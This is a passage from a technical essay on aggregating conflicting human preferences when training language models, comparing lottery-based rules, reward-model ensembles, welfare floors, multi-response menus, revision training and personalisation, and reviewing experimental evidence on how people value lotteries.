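The second problem is that adding near-copies of a response raises their combined probability. Suppose a rewording of a is added to the three-group profile, with the same win rates against b and c, and people split evenly between the two versions. Each version has a lowest win rate of 0.40, so together they get 57% of the probability, and b and c drop to 25% and 18%. With ten versions, the total for a would be 87%. Random dictatorship would not change the shares of b and c, because the versions of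 a would divide its 40% among themselves.

### Ensembles of reward models

Another approach replaces the single reward model with several, each representing a coherent point of view. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, by Halpern, Micha and colleagues, gives each reward function a weight. It calls the ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of reward functions that score the first higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. The error is the average squared difference between these shares. In the two-group split, an ensemble of one reward function with weight 0.6 that scores A higher and another with weight 0.4 that scores B higher would be perfectly calibrated.

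The method requires data on how annotators split on each pair, but not on who they are, so it can't recover the true groups. In the example with x, y and z, both populations correspond to perfectly calibrated ensembles. Drawing a reward function according to its weight and choosing its favourite response would give a different lottery for each ensemble, and the data can't determine which is right. Halpern and colleagues accept this and look for any ensemble that fits the pairwise shares.

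Finding a perfect fit is computationally hard (NP-hard) even with one prompt and exact vote shares. But for any target error ε, a number of reward functions proportional to 1/ε is enough for an approximate fit, however large the population. Halpern and colleagues also prove that, if the reward functions aren't too complex, an ensemble's error on enough sampled comparisons is close to its error on the whole population, apart from a constant that arises because each pair has only a few annotators.

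In practice they train one reward model at a time, each to correct the errors left by the earlier ones, and then adjust the weights. They tested this with up to eight models built on Llama-3-8B and four datasets of comparisons, one of which used model-based scores in place of human annotators. On prompts held out from training, two to four models were enough to achieve a lower calibration error than a single deterministic reward that always sides with the majority, and the gains tapered off at about six. When the models ranked 100 responses to each of 50 new prompts, their rankings often differed considerably.

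This comparison is less demanding than it may sound. A deterministic reward effectively predicts 100% or 0% for each pair, so its squared error is at least 0.16 on a pair where people split 60–40. A single Bradley–Terry model could predict 60% and have no error on that pair. The experiment therefore does not show whether several reward models match people's choices better than one model whose scores the developer reads as probabilities.

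### Rewarding balance between groups

The second view bases the probabilities on how well each group does. One version, maximin, maximises the utility of the worst-off group. With the earlier values of 1 and 0 in the two-group split, this means giving each response half the time. Group size doesn't affect the result, so it would be the same for groups of 99% and 1%.

In the three-group profile, with places worth 1, 0.5 and 0, the groups' expected utilities are

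- 40% group: p_a + 0.5 · p_b
- 35% group: p_b + 0.5 · p_c
- 25% group: p_c + 0.5 · p_a

These always add up to 1.5, so the lowest can't exceed 0.5. Only the lottery that gives each response a third of the time brings all three to 0.5.

Population-weighted Nash welfare does take group size into account, because it maximises the sum of the logarithms of the groups' utilities, each weighted by that group's share of the population. It gives 60–40 in the two-group split because 0.6 · ln q + 0.4 · ln(1 − q), where q is the probability of A, is highest when 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q). More generally, if each group values only its own favourite, Nash welfare gives the same lottery as random dictatorship.

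They differ when people also value their second choices. The table applies the main rules to the three-group profile, with rounded figures.

| Rule | Probabilities of a, b, c | Utility of 40% group | Utility of 35% group | Utility of 25% group | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Maximal lottery | 50%, 20%, 30% | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
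| Random dictatorship | 40%, 35%, 25% | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Nash welfare | 38%, 43%, 18% | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Maximin | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A group's share of the probability can differ from its share of satisfaction. Under random dictatorship, the 25% group does almost as well as the 35% group because its second choice is a, the most common response. In this example, Nash welfare makes the groups' utilities proportional to their sizes, at 0.6, 0.525 and 0.375. This requires giving b more often than a, although more people rank a first.

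Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their axiom ignores lower rankings, which they leave to future work. This matters most when a good compromise is nobody's first choice, because random dictatorship never selects it. A supporter of proportional shares could reply that first choices are easier to establish than utilities, and that a rule using only first choices gives people no reason to exaggerate how much they care.

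The rules that reward balance do need utilities, and their results can depend on how one measures utility. If the minority in the two-group split valued B at 3 instead of 1, maximin would give B only 25% of the time. The group with more at stake would get its preferred response less often because it valued that response more. A group could also gain by understating its satisfaction.

Multiplying one group's utilities by a constant doesn't affect the lottery that Nash welfare selects, so the lottery would stay at 60–40 in that case. Adding a constant to them, which moves their zero point, can change the lottery. If the majority valued A at 2 and B at 1, the gap between the two responses would be the same as before, but Nash welfare would give A only 20% of the time. Choices don't reveal the zero point, so someone has to set it on other grounds.

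### From MaxMin-RLHF to limits on harm

In 2024 Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues applied the maximin idea to language models in a method called MaxMin-RLHF. As Kim and colleagues summarise it, the method learns a mixture of reward functions with the expectation–maximisation algorithm, which alternates between estimating which group the data come from and refitting each group's reward. It then trains the policy to maximise the utility of the worst-off group. Chakraborty and colleagues also proved that a model trained on one reward can't serve sufficiently different groups equitably.

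Other work in the same year pursued the maximin goal without a separate reward model, or compared it with Nash welfare and average utility. Kim and colleagues object that such methods generally assume the developer knows which group each annotator belongs to, when in practice groups are often implicit or unobservable. They therefore estimate shares from anonymous comparisons.

Wojtowicz and colleagues take a more flexible approach, in which the developer maximises total utility on condition that nobody's expected utility falls below a chosen floor. Suppose each group in the two-group split must get an expected utility of at least 0.3. Always giving A would break this condition, so the best policy gives A 70% of the time. Maximin is the special case in which the developer sets the floor as high as possible for everyone, here at 0.5.

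They prove that maximising total utility with floors amounts to maximising a weighted sum, with extra weight only for people who would otherwise fall below their floors. In the example, the minority's weight rises from 0.4 to 0.6. At those weights every lottery has the same score, so the floor determines the choice of the 70–30 lottery. Each floor cuts a corner off the set of achievable utilities, so the best remaining point can be a mixed policy even though the objective is still linear.

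This gives a reason to randomise that doesn't depend on valuing lotteries for their own sake. But the floors apply to a person's utility across all the queries the model will face, so the developer can also compensate someone who loses on one query by letting them win on another. A standard property of linear programs implies that some optimal solution randomises on no more queries than there are binding floors. A model that answers thousands of queries could therefore satisfy a few floors while giving a fixed response to almost every query.

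Wojtowicz and colleagues tested these rules on 2,387 annotators of AI responses, describing each response by 15 features. They compared each person's welfare under each rule with their welfare under a model that chooses between the two options by coin toss. Maximising total utility, standard RLHF and random dictatorship each left some people worse off than the coin toss did. In the two-group split, for example, random dictatorship gives the minority B 40% of the time, while a coin toss would give it B 50% of the time.

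With floors, nobody fell below the chosen level, and average welfare dropped further as the floor rose. A small number of people with binding floors accounted for this drop. The results depend on the features capturing what people care about, and Wojtowicz and colleagues don't claim that 15 features are enough.

### Groups with harmful wishes

Suppose 1% of annotators prefer a reply that helps the user hurt someone. Under random dictatorship the model gives that reply 1% of the time, or about 10,000 times per million such requests. Under population-proportional alignment the developer can't reduce the probability to zero, because every response that someone ranks first must get some of its share. If the two sides value the replies in opposite ways, as in the two-group split, maximin gives the harmful reply half the time.

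The usual reply is to share probability only among responses that meet a safety standard. Halpern and colleagues recommend sampling from their ensemble mainly for creative work and recommendations, subject to safety constraints. On highly contested or sensitive topics, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer, though they warn that an apparently neutral answer can be biased. Limiting the sharing rule in this way seems right, but it means the rule doesn't settle the most serious conflicts. Someone must still decide which responses are admissible, and people will disagree about that too.

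Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove extreme reward functions from an ensemble without losing too much calibration. They count a reward function as an outlier if its rate of disagreement with a randomly chosen annotator exceeds a multiple of the best single reward function's rate, plus a margin. The multiple must be at least 2. In one of their datasets, an average of only 63% of annotators sided with the majority, so even the best reward function disagrees with annotators about 37% of the time. At a multiple of 2, an outlier would have to disagree more than 74% of the time, and the theorem does not rule out an ensemble made up entirely of outliers. Larger multiples limit the weight of outliers but soon push the threshold past 100%, so the guarantee is weakest in divided populations, where the developer most needs it.

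Floors can protect everyone else from a harmful minority, because a policy that hurts many people would break their floors. But the harmful minority has floors too. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that including the few people whose floors bind leaves everyone else worse off, and nothing in the mathematics distinguishes a person with an unusual faith from a person who wants to hurt someone. The developer has to make that distinction when setting the floors.

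### One response after the draw

A lottery can be fair before the draw, in the sense that appealed to Diamond, but each user still receives only one response. In the two-group split, suppose the model's users have the same preferences as its annotators. If the model always gives A, 60% of users get the response they prefer. A 60–40 lottery lowers this to 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), so giving the minority its share leaves more users with the response they like less.

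Proponents can reply that the 60% figure doesn't show who bears the loss. Always giving A leaves the same people dissatisfied, whereas the lottery gives everyone some chance of getting the response they prefer. If a member of the minority sends 50 prompts on which the groups disagree in this way, and the model draws afresh each time, they can expect their preferred response about 20 times. This is also a reason to draw a new person for each query under random dictatorship. Drawing one person for the whole deployment would produce the same expected utilities, but every response would then follow that person's preferences.

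The reply is weaker for someone who needs help once. A grieving user who wants a secular response and receives a religious one benefits little from having had a chance of getting the other. Halpern and colleagues suggest two other uses for their ensemble that avoid this problem. The system can show responses from several policies together or combine them into one, or it can choose the policy that best fits a preference the user has stated. Either use could serve both groups without randomising, so these uses support learning a range of viewpoints but not sampling from them.

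## The case for avoiding randomisation

The rules discussed so far take the responses and the audience as given, and differ only in how often they give each response. A developer could try changing the responses or the audience instead, by writing a better compromise, showing several responses at once, letting users ask for another try, or finding out what each user wants. None of these options depends on whether the pooled preference over lotteries is convex.

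### A compromise that everyone can accept

Suppose the three-group profile has a fourth response, d, which every group values at 0.6. Each group still values its first, second and third choices among a, b and c at 1, 0.5 and 0, so everyone ranks d just behind their favourite. Response d therefore beats a by 60 to 40, b by 65 to 35 and c by 75 to 25. The majorities among a, b and c still form a cycle, but d is a Condorcet winner, so the maximal lottery always selects d.

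Most of the other rules also choose d. Maximising average utility does, since d averages 0.6, compared with 0.55 for b. So do Nash welfare and maximin, the latter because no lottery over a, b and c can give every group more than 0.5. But random dictatorship gives d no probability, although all three groups would be better off with d than with the lottery that rule produces. The proportional algorithm from Kim and colleagues gives d a probability of only 37.5%.

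If every group instead values d at 0.4, everyone ranks it third, and it loses to a by 65 to 35, to b by 75 to 25 and to c by 60 to 40. It also loses to the lottery that gives a, b and c a third of the time each, because that lottery is worth 0.5 to every group. At intermediate values, the rules can disagree. For example, if every group values d at 0.52, d is the Condorcet winner and the best choice under maximin, but b is still the best under averaging.

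The case for compromise depends on how good a compromise someone can write. Unlike the midpoint between two budgets, a text combining a, b and c may be worth much less to people than a lottery over them. For example, half of one treatment plan followed by half of another may be worse than either plan. The developer has to write the compromise and then ask people how it compares with a, b and c.

One kind of blend sets out several reasonable views side by side. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues called this Overton pluralism in 2024, after the Overton window, the range of opinions considered acceptable in public debate. A reply to the grieving user could offer some words for religious people and some for non-religious people. This is honest about the disagreement and gives most readers something they can use. But the reply is longer, the reader has to find the part meant for them, and somebody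 must decide which views are reasonable.

Such a reply can also be contentious itself. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, imagine two groups of users who ask which company makes the best phones. One group's favourite answer is that it depends on what you prioritise. The other ranks that answer last, below two that each praise a particular brand.

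### Showing several responses

The system could also show users several separate responses and let them choose. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) study a setting where a model draws k responses to a prompt and a rival policy gives one. The model loses if the user strictly prefers the rival's response to all k of the model's. They ask how often the model can avoid losing to the strongest rival when the user is chosen at random.

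They prove that for every k there is a policy that wins or ties at least k/(k+1) of the time when the developer draws k independent responses from it. That is half the time with one response, two thirds with two and 90% with nine. The figure approaches 100% as k grows, which is why they call the goal universal alignment.

The proof uses a game with k + 1 players. Each player submits one response, and a player wins if a random user strictly prefers their response to all the others. The game is symmetric, so it has an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same policy. Each player then has the same chance of winning, at most 1/(k+1). No player can gain by switching policies, so no other policy can beat k draws from this one with probability greater than 1/(k+1).

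No method can guarantee more in general. Suppose there is a huge number of responses and every possible ranking of them is equally common. Whichever k responses the model shows, a rival can offer another that one user in every k + 1 prefers to all k.

Repeated sampling from the NLHF policy doesn't provide this guarantee. In the two-group split, that policy always gives A, so all ten samples are A and 40% of users still prefer B. Cai and Zheng make the majority arbitrarily narrow, which keeps the success rate close to one half however many samples the model draws. For k = 2, the equilibrium of their three-player game gives A only about 55% of the time, and a pair of draws loses to either response just 12% of the time.

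The problem arises when there is a Condorcet winner. In the three-group profile, the NLHF policy is a lottery of 50% a, 20% b and 30% c. Two draws from it lose to b 26% of the time and to a or c less often, which is below the guaranteed maximum of one third.

This approach keeps the random draw but makes it matter less, because the draw only provides options and the user chooses between them. Independent draws are an inefficient way to get variety because they are often identical. In the two-group split, showing A and B together would satisfy everyone, whereas two draws from the 55–45 policy leave 24% of users without the response they prefer. A policy could instead choose the whole set of responses together. Cai and Zheng consider this but think it impractical, because the number of possible sets grows exponentially with k and standard training produces one response at a time.

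Voting theorists have also studied fixed menus, including Condorcet winning sets, which are groups of options such that no majority prefers any outside option to all of the group's members. In the three-group profile, a and b form such a set, since only 25% of people prefer c to both. Moses Charikar and colleagues proved in 2025 that a Condorcet winning set of at most six options always exists. Such a menu needs no lottery, but up to half of users may still prefer a particular outside response to everything on it. Six draws from the right policy reduce that limit to one in seven.

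Cai and Zheng have not tested their method on language models. They also acknowledge that users may not want to read many responses, and that software that chooses for them will make mistakes. A policy designed for a long menu may serve people badly if they read only the first item. A policy designed for nine responses has a guarantee of only 10% for a single draw, compared with 50% for NLHF.

### Revising the first response

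Users often reject a response and ask for another, and the system can take the rejected one into account. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, train a model for this situation. The name comes from Stackelberg games, in which one player moves first and the other sees the move before replying. A leader writes the first response, and a follower reads the prompt and that response, then writes another that people should prefer. Training rewards the leader for responses that do well even against the follower's best reply.

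In the three-group profile, without a KL penalty, the follower's best reply to a is c, to b is a, and to c is b. Against these replies, 40% of people prefer a, 35% prefer b and 25% prefer c. The leader therefore always gives a, since it keeps the most support against the follower's best reply.

The leader has no reason to randomise because the follower sees its actual response before replying. In the NLHF game, by contrast, both players choose at the same time, and a predictable choice is easy to beat. Each response the leader could give has a fixed score, its win rate against the best reply, so a mixed policy can't beat the best pure one. The two can tie, as they do when the three groups are equally large. Adding a KL penalty makes the leader randomise somewhat, as it does in ordinary RLHF.

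Pásztor and colleagues argue that this helps users who keep asking until they get what they want. With three equal groups, two draws from the NLHF lottery include a user's favourite 56% of the time, and three draws include it 70% of the time. With a leader and follower, the figures are 67% for two responses and 100% for three, because the follower moves around the cycle. The table gives the corresponding figures for the three-group profile and adds a simple alternative that samples from the lottery but skips any response the user has already seen.

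| Responses seen | Leader, then follower | NLHF lottery | NLHF lottery without repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 65% | 55% | 67% |
| 3 | 100% | 69% | 100% |

Most of the advantage in this example therefore comes from not repeating a response. Skipping repeats is harder with real text, where two differently worded responses can mean much the same thing, so a trained follower may still be useful.

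The follower also learns what the population would prefer to the last response, which may not be what this user would prefer. In the two-group split, no response beats A, so the follower's best reply to A is A again, and a member of the minority could keep asking and never see B.

Pásztor and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model. They used a dataset of 11,826 dialogues that people had rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and treated the five qualities as five annotators with different preferences. They compared responses using a preference model fitted to these ratings. The leader roughly tied with a model trained by an NLHF method. The follower's revisions beat that model's responses 59% of the time and the leader's first responses 60.5% of the time. The NLHF model's responses did not improve when it was asked to revise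 them, which suggests that the follower's advantage came from its training in revision and not just from a second attempt.

They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark where another AI model compares responses, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 9% before this training to 35% for the leader and 45% for the follower. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, the original model scored 67%, the leader 72% and the follower 62%. So revised responses were more appealing but less reliable at following instructions. These experiments used AI judges, and conflicts between qualities like brevity and completeness may be easier to resolve than conflicts between people's values.

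### Finding out what each user wants

If the system knew which group each user belonged to, it could give everyone in the two-group split the response they prefer. The 2024 paper with the phone example is an early theoretical study of how to learn such personal preferences. The main difficulty is that one person rarely supplies enough comparisons to fit a whole reward model. Park and colleagues therefore assume that people's rewards share a common structure:

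r_i(y) = θ_i · ψ(y)

Here ψ(y) is a short list of numbers describing response y, learned from everyone's comparisons, and θ_i lists person i's weights on those numbers. Suppose there are 1,000 people and each response has 1,000 raw features, which a linear ψ condenses into 10. The developer must then estimate about 20,000 numbers, compared with a million if each person had a weight for every raw feature. For a new user, the developer can keep ψ and fit only the 10 weights.

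Training a separate language model for each person may still be impractical, so the paper also describes sorting people into clusters and training one policy per cluster. More clusters match individual preferences more closely but leave less data for each policy. With too few clusters, at least one policy must again serve people who disagree, as happens when a developer sorts the three-group profile into two clusters.

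Chatbot companies have since begun to save information about their users for this purpose, but a system often knows little about the person it is talking to. It can then guess or ask. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model this choice. (The two papers have different lead authors named Park.)

Suppose a user wants a travel itinerary with ten slots, each for a museum or a café. One type of user usually prefers museums and the other cafés, but for each slot, an individual user has a 10% chance of preferring the opposite of their type's usual choice. Each question the system asks settles one slot, and the system guesses the rest. In the basic model, the effort of answering a question cancels out the benefit of getting that slot right, so the user's utility is the number of slots the system guesses correctly.

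If the two types are equally common, guessing all ten slots gets five right on average. Asking one question raises the average to about 7.4, because each of the other nine slots matches the answer with probability 82%. A second question lowers it to about 6.6, because the extra information isn't worth the effort. If instead 90% of users lean towards museums, planning ten museums without asking averages 8.2, while asking one question averages 7.4. Not asking then gives the best average, but the plan gets nine slots right on average for museum lovers and only one for café lovers.

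Park and colleagues prove that some deterministic reply always maximises expected ex post welfare, even if the welfare function gives extra weight to people who do badly. This follows from the averaging argument used earlier to show that a pure policy is optimal under ex post welfare. Someone who judges policies ex ante can accept this lemma and still think it fairer to plan cafés some of the time, because café lovers deserve a chance.

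A mixed itinerary may do better than either extreme. Suppose half of users value only museums and the other half value only cafés. Ten museums gives the first half a utility of 10 and the second half 0, while five museums and five cafés gives everyone 5. The average is the same, but the mixed itinerary scores higher under any strictly concave welfare function. It also gives each user the same expected utility as a 50–50 lottery between the extremes, without the risk, because each slot adds its value separately. A condolence message or a diagnosis usually can't be divided up in this way.

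Concern for inequality also changes how many questions the system should ask. Park and colleagues used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counted each person's top two as liked, and subtracted 0.3 of the value of a correct guess from a user's utility for each question. Asking four questions maximised average utility. With a strong aversion to inequality, the best number rose to nine, and with an even stronger aversion it rose to all ten, which gave everyone the same utility. This pattern depends on the penalty per question being small. When the penalty equals the value of a correct guess, asking all ten questions leaves every user with zero utility, and under extreme aversion to inequality it is best to ask none.

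The model assumes that the distribution of preferences in the population is known and that everyone finds questions equally burdensome. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true. Someone who has just lost a relative, for example, may find even one question about their beliefs intrusive.

### Privacy, exposure and shared outputs

Personalisation requires information that people may not want to give. Park and colleagues assume that the system asks about particular features and never about a user's type, partly because a traveller may not want to reveal their finances. But indirect questions offer limited protection. In the itinerary example with equally common types, the system can infer a user's type with 90% confidence from one answer about one slot. If the types were religious and secular users, it would have learned something sensitive without asking about it directly.

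Personalisation may also make responses less varied for each person, even if it makes them more varied across the population. That seems fine for itineraries, and probably for condolences. On political questions, a user who always receives the answer their group prefers may rarely see a good argument for another view. An Overton response would show them one every time, and a lottery would do so occasionally. It is uncertain how much this matters, and it has to be weighed against the annoyance of long answers to simple questions.

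Some outputs have to be the same for everyone. A school may need one handout for a whole class, and an AI agent acting for a committee can send only one version of a letter. If a request endangers other people, tailoring the response to the user ignores those with the most at stake. Showing several options only moves the disagreement to whoever has to choose among them. A good compromise would still help in these cases, but if nobody can write one, the developer or the group needs a rule for choosing among the original responses.

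## Do people's preferences between responses extend to lotteries over them?

Any rule that selects a lottery over responses relies on an assumption about how people value lotteries. Annotators normally compare individual responses, so their labels can't be used to test that assumption. The case for averaging assumes that people value a lottery by its expected utility, while the theorem behind maximal lotteries assumes the pairwise-comparison extension, under which people prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give the better response.

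### One ranking, two extrapolations

Suppose someone ranks four responses a, b, c and d from best to worst. Brandl and Brandt use this ranking to compare three policies:

- P always gives c.
- Q gives a 40% of the time and d 60% of the time.
- R gives b 60% of the time and d 40% of the time.

Under the pairwise-comparison extension, these policies form another Steinhaus–Trybula cycle for everyone with this ranking: P beats Q by 60 to 40, Q beats R by 40 to 36, and R beats P by 60 to 40.

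Expected utility never produces a cycle, but the ranking doesn't determine which policy is best. In the table, a has a value of 1 and d has a value of 0.

| Value of b | Value of c | Utility of P | Utility of Q | Utility of R | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.48 | P |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Q |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.54 | R |

Other values produce the remaining orders of the three policies. The people in the table and someone who follows the pairwise-comparison extension would all label every pair of responses identically. If one of them were the only user, the choice of extrapolation wouldn't matter, because both extrapolations favour always giving a. It matters when other people rank a low and the developer is considering a lottery.

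### Violations of independence

Expected utility implies an axiom called independence. If you prefer p to q, you should also prefer a coin toss between p and r to a coin toss between q and r. Brandl and Brandt point to reviews of experiments in which people systematically violate this axiom. The best-known example comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. It involves two choices:

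- $1 million for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- An 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million.

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. In each choice, the two options share an 89% chance of the same result, which is $1 million in the first and nothing in the second. An expected-utility maximiser ignores this shared part, so one who takes the certain million in the first choice should also take the 11% chance of $1 million in the second.

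The pairwise-comparison extension doesn't fit the pattern either. In the first choice, the gamble gives the better result 10% of the time and the worse result 1% of the time, so someone following the extension would gamble. In the second, they would choose the $5 million option, which gives the better result 10% of the time and the worse result 9.9% of the time.

Two-sided convexity can still hold, however, because SSB utility, which scores pairs of outcomes, doesn't require independence. Suppose the score φ is 1 for $5 million over $1 million, 11 for $1 million over nothing, and 13 for $5 million over nothing. Someone with these scores prefers the certain $1 million in the first choice, because 0.01 × 11 exceeds 0.10 × 1, and the chance of $5 million in the second. Expected utility would require the score for $5 million over nothing to be 12, the sum of the other two. The Allais pattern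 therefore counts against both of the usual extrapolations, but not against convexity.

### Cyclic choices between lotteries

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, looked for cycles in people's choices between lotteries. They designed 11 sets of three money lotteries and asked 100 students at the University of Warwick to choose twice between each pair in a set. Each student then played out one randomly drawn question for cash.

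In one set of lotteries, X pays £15, £15 or £3 with equal chances, Y pays £10 for certain, and Z pays £27, £5 or £5 with equal chances. X pays more than Y two times in three, Y pays more than Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. Someone who follows the pairwise-comparison extension would therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

The students' choices formed cycles 59% of the time in this set. The average across ten of the sets was about 26%, and the rate in the eleventh, a control, was 6%. But most of the cycles ran opposite to the direction that the pairwise-comparison extension implies, with Y chosen over X, Z over Y and X over Z. These made up about 19 of the 26 percentage points, and only 7 were in the direction the extension implies. These figures are hard to reconcile with Brandl and Brandt's citation of the study as significant evidence for the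 extension.

Some of the cycles might be mistakes. Pooled choices, like majority preferences, can also look cyclic when people have consistent but different rankings. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, used the repeated choices to estimate how often people chose against their own preferences. He found convincing evidence of cycles in three of the 11 sets, all in the reverse direction. In the set described above, 26 students made the reverse cycle both times, and nobody twice made the cycle that the pairwise-comparison extension implies. His error model fitted that set badly but the other two well. He concluded that the data rule out the extension as a description of how these people chose. Butler (2020) accepted in a reply, *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, that the evidence for the reverse cycles was more convincing.

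Birnbaum thought these cycles fit better with regret, where people give extra weight to large differences between what they got and what they could have had. Some SSB utilities produce the same cycles, so the cycles are compatible with two-sided convexity. But Brandl and Brandt's theorem doesn't allow those utilities, because they depend on more than a person's ranking.

Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, then reran four of the sets with 24 students, who made each choice 60 times. He excluded two for answering almost at random. Of the other 22, seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time, but only one made choices compatible with the pairwise-comparison extension throughout. For 20 of the 22, the most common pattern of choices was a consistent ranking.

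Two extra questions in this experiment, included to catch random answers, bear more directly on convexity. One offered $8 for certain or equal chances of $8, $9 and $10. Most people almost always chose the better option on these questions, but five chose the worse one more than half the time, and two did so every time. Birnbaum suggests that they consistently picked the option with the narrower range of prizes. If they prefer $10 to $8, taking the certain $8 violates even one-sided convexity, because every prize in the lottery is at least as good as $8. They may have been using a shortcut to get through hundreds of questions, but a strong dislike of unpredictability would produce the same choices.

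### People who choose to randomise

Other experiments suggest that some people *like* lotteries between options. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked people the same questions several times. Some repetitions were far apart, and others came in a row after a warning that the question would be repeated. A large majority varied their answers in both cases, and people who varied them more in one case tended to do so in the other. Forgetting is a poor explanation for the different answers given in a row, because people knew they were answering the same question again. If only one of the answers will count, giving different answers amounts to choosing a lottery. In a 2018 experiment by Nadja Dwenger, Dorothea Kübler and Georg Weizsäcker, 53% of participants let a free coin toss decide.

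Theories of deliberate randomisation, which date back to Mark Machina's work in 1985, treat this as a real preference. They assume that someone offered A or B considers every lottery between the two and chooses the one they like most. In a version by Simone Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, a person is unsure which of several utility functions to use. For each function, the person works out the certain amount of money that would be as good as the lottery, then values the lottery at the lowest of these amounts.

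AI responses have no such money values, but the same kind of caution could apply to expected utilities. Suppose that on one view of what matters, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, and on another, A is worth 0.4 and B is worth 1. Someone who scores each policy by the lower of its two expected utilities gives "always A" 0.4 and "always B" 0. Their best policy is to give A 62.5% of the time and B otherwise, which has an expected utility of 0.625 on both views.

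Like the earlier example of caution between two valuations, this preference satisfies the one-sided definition of convexity but not the two-sided one, because the best lottery mixes two worse policies. No expected utility or SSB utility can represent the preferences of anyone who strictly prefers a mixture to each of the policies it combines.

The cautious person would still label A as better than B. If everyone were like them, the labels would be unanimous and the best policy would still be mixed. People can therefore prefer randomising even when they all agree that A is better, and a 60–40 split in the labels doesn't show how strong that preference is.

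The finding has held up in later work. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, found the same persistent variation and showed that task difficulty didn't explain it. People varied their answers more when there was a conflict between prominent features of the lotteries, such as the chances of the best and worst outcomes. Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, repeated the experiment while tracking participants' mouse movements. They interpret these movements as evidence of deliberate randomisation too.

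The interpretation remains disputed. People might also accept a free coin toss because they are indifferent or want to avoid responsibility, and some economists attribute most of the variation to noise. The main experiments also used lotteries over money, and someone who hedges between two gambles may not want to hedge between two answers to a medical question.

### Why a mixture of texts may be worse than either text

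Users may want the same answer when they ask the same question again. Suppose someone values A at 1 and B at 0.9. If a policy gives A with probability q, two separate draws differ with probability 2q(1 − q). Let the person subtract half of this probability from the policy's expected value:

V(q) = 0.9 + 0.1q − 0.5 · 2q(1 − q)

"Always A" scores 1, "always B" scores 0.9, and the even mixture scores 0.70. The person prefers getting either response for certain to the mixture, so the preference fails even the one-sided definition of convexity. The weight on inconsistency here is 0.5, but the even mixture scores below "always B" at any weight above 0.1. This weight cannot be inferred from the person's choice of A over B.

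A developer could avoid the inconsistency by drawing once per user and remembering the result. But with a 60–40 lottery, two users who ask the same question would still get different answers 48% of the time. Nobody is likely to mind if the question is how to phrase a condolence card, but many people would object if two customers with the same complaint asked whether they were owed a refund and one was told yes and the other no. Diamond's coin toss is meant to be fair because everyone gets a chance, but these customers may think fairness requires giving them the same answer.

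Preferences can also violate one-sided convexity when people treat a response as unacceptable. Their preferences are still convex if they only give it a very low utility. But some people may apply a pass-or-fail test, under which any policy that never gives the dangerous response d is better than any policy that sometimes does. Suppose they compare the policies that fail by expected utility, with utilities of 1 for a, 0.3 for c and 0 for d. A policy that gives a 90% of the time and d 10% of the time scores 0.90. "Always c" is better because it passes the test. Giving a 95% of the time and d 5% of the time also fails the test, but it is better because it scores 0.95. An even mixture of these two better policies still sometimes gives d and scores only 0.625, so it is worse than the original policy.

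Repeated use can also make mixing attractive. A parent who asks for a bedtime story every night would probably be annoyed to get the same one each time. If we turn the penalty in the formula into a bonus of the same size, the best policy gives A 55% of the time and scores about 1.20, more than either pure policy. Alternating between A and B scores higher still, averaging 1.45 over two nights, because the two stories always differ. Someone who likes variety may therefore want a system that remembers what it has already told them, rather than one that draws independently each night.

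The same person could want a consistent answer about medication and a different story every night. Someone who uses the model only once has no earlier response to compare, so consistency and variety don't affect what they receive. A preference over lotteries therefore has to specify how often people will use the model and for what.

### Whether the labels express preferences at all

Inferring preferences over lotteries from labels also assumes that annotators have real preferences between single responses. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often lack such preferences. They cite decades of survey research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Annotators may also misread the task.

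Some annotators rated identical or similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, 20% of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, 36% did. One annotator gave the same routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 100 and 0 to two similarly dangerous requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls.

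Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 57% of 44 large discrepancies on identical PRISM material to annotators having no real opinion. This percentage depends on their judgement about which material could give anyone grounds for a preference, and it covers only cases they had already selected as inconsistent. They found a more practical problem in PluriHarms, where removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. This doesn't show that their ratings were more accurate, and a developer who removes the others may also remove people with more permissive views.

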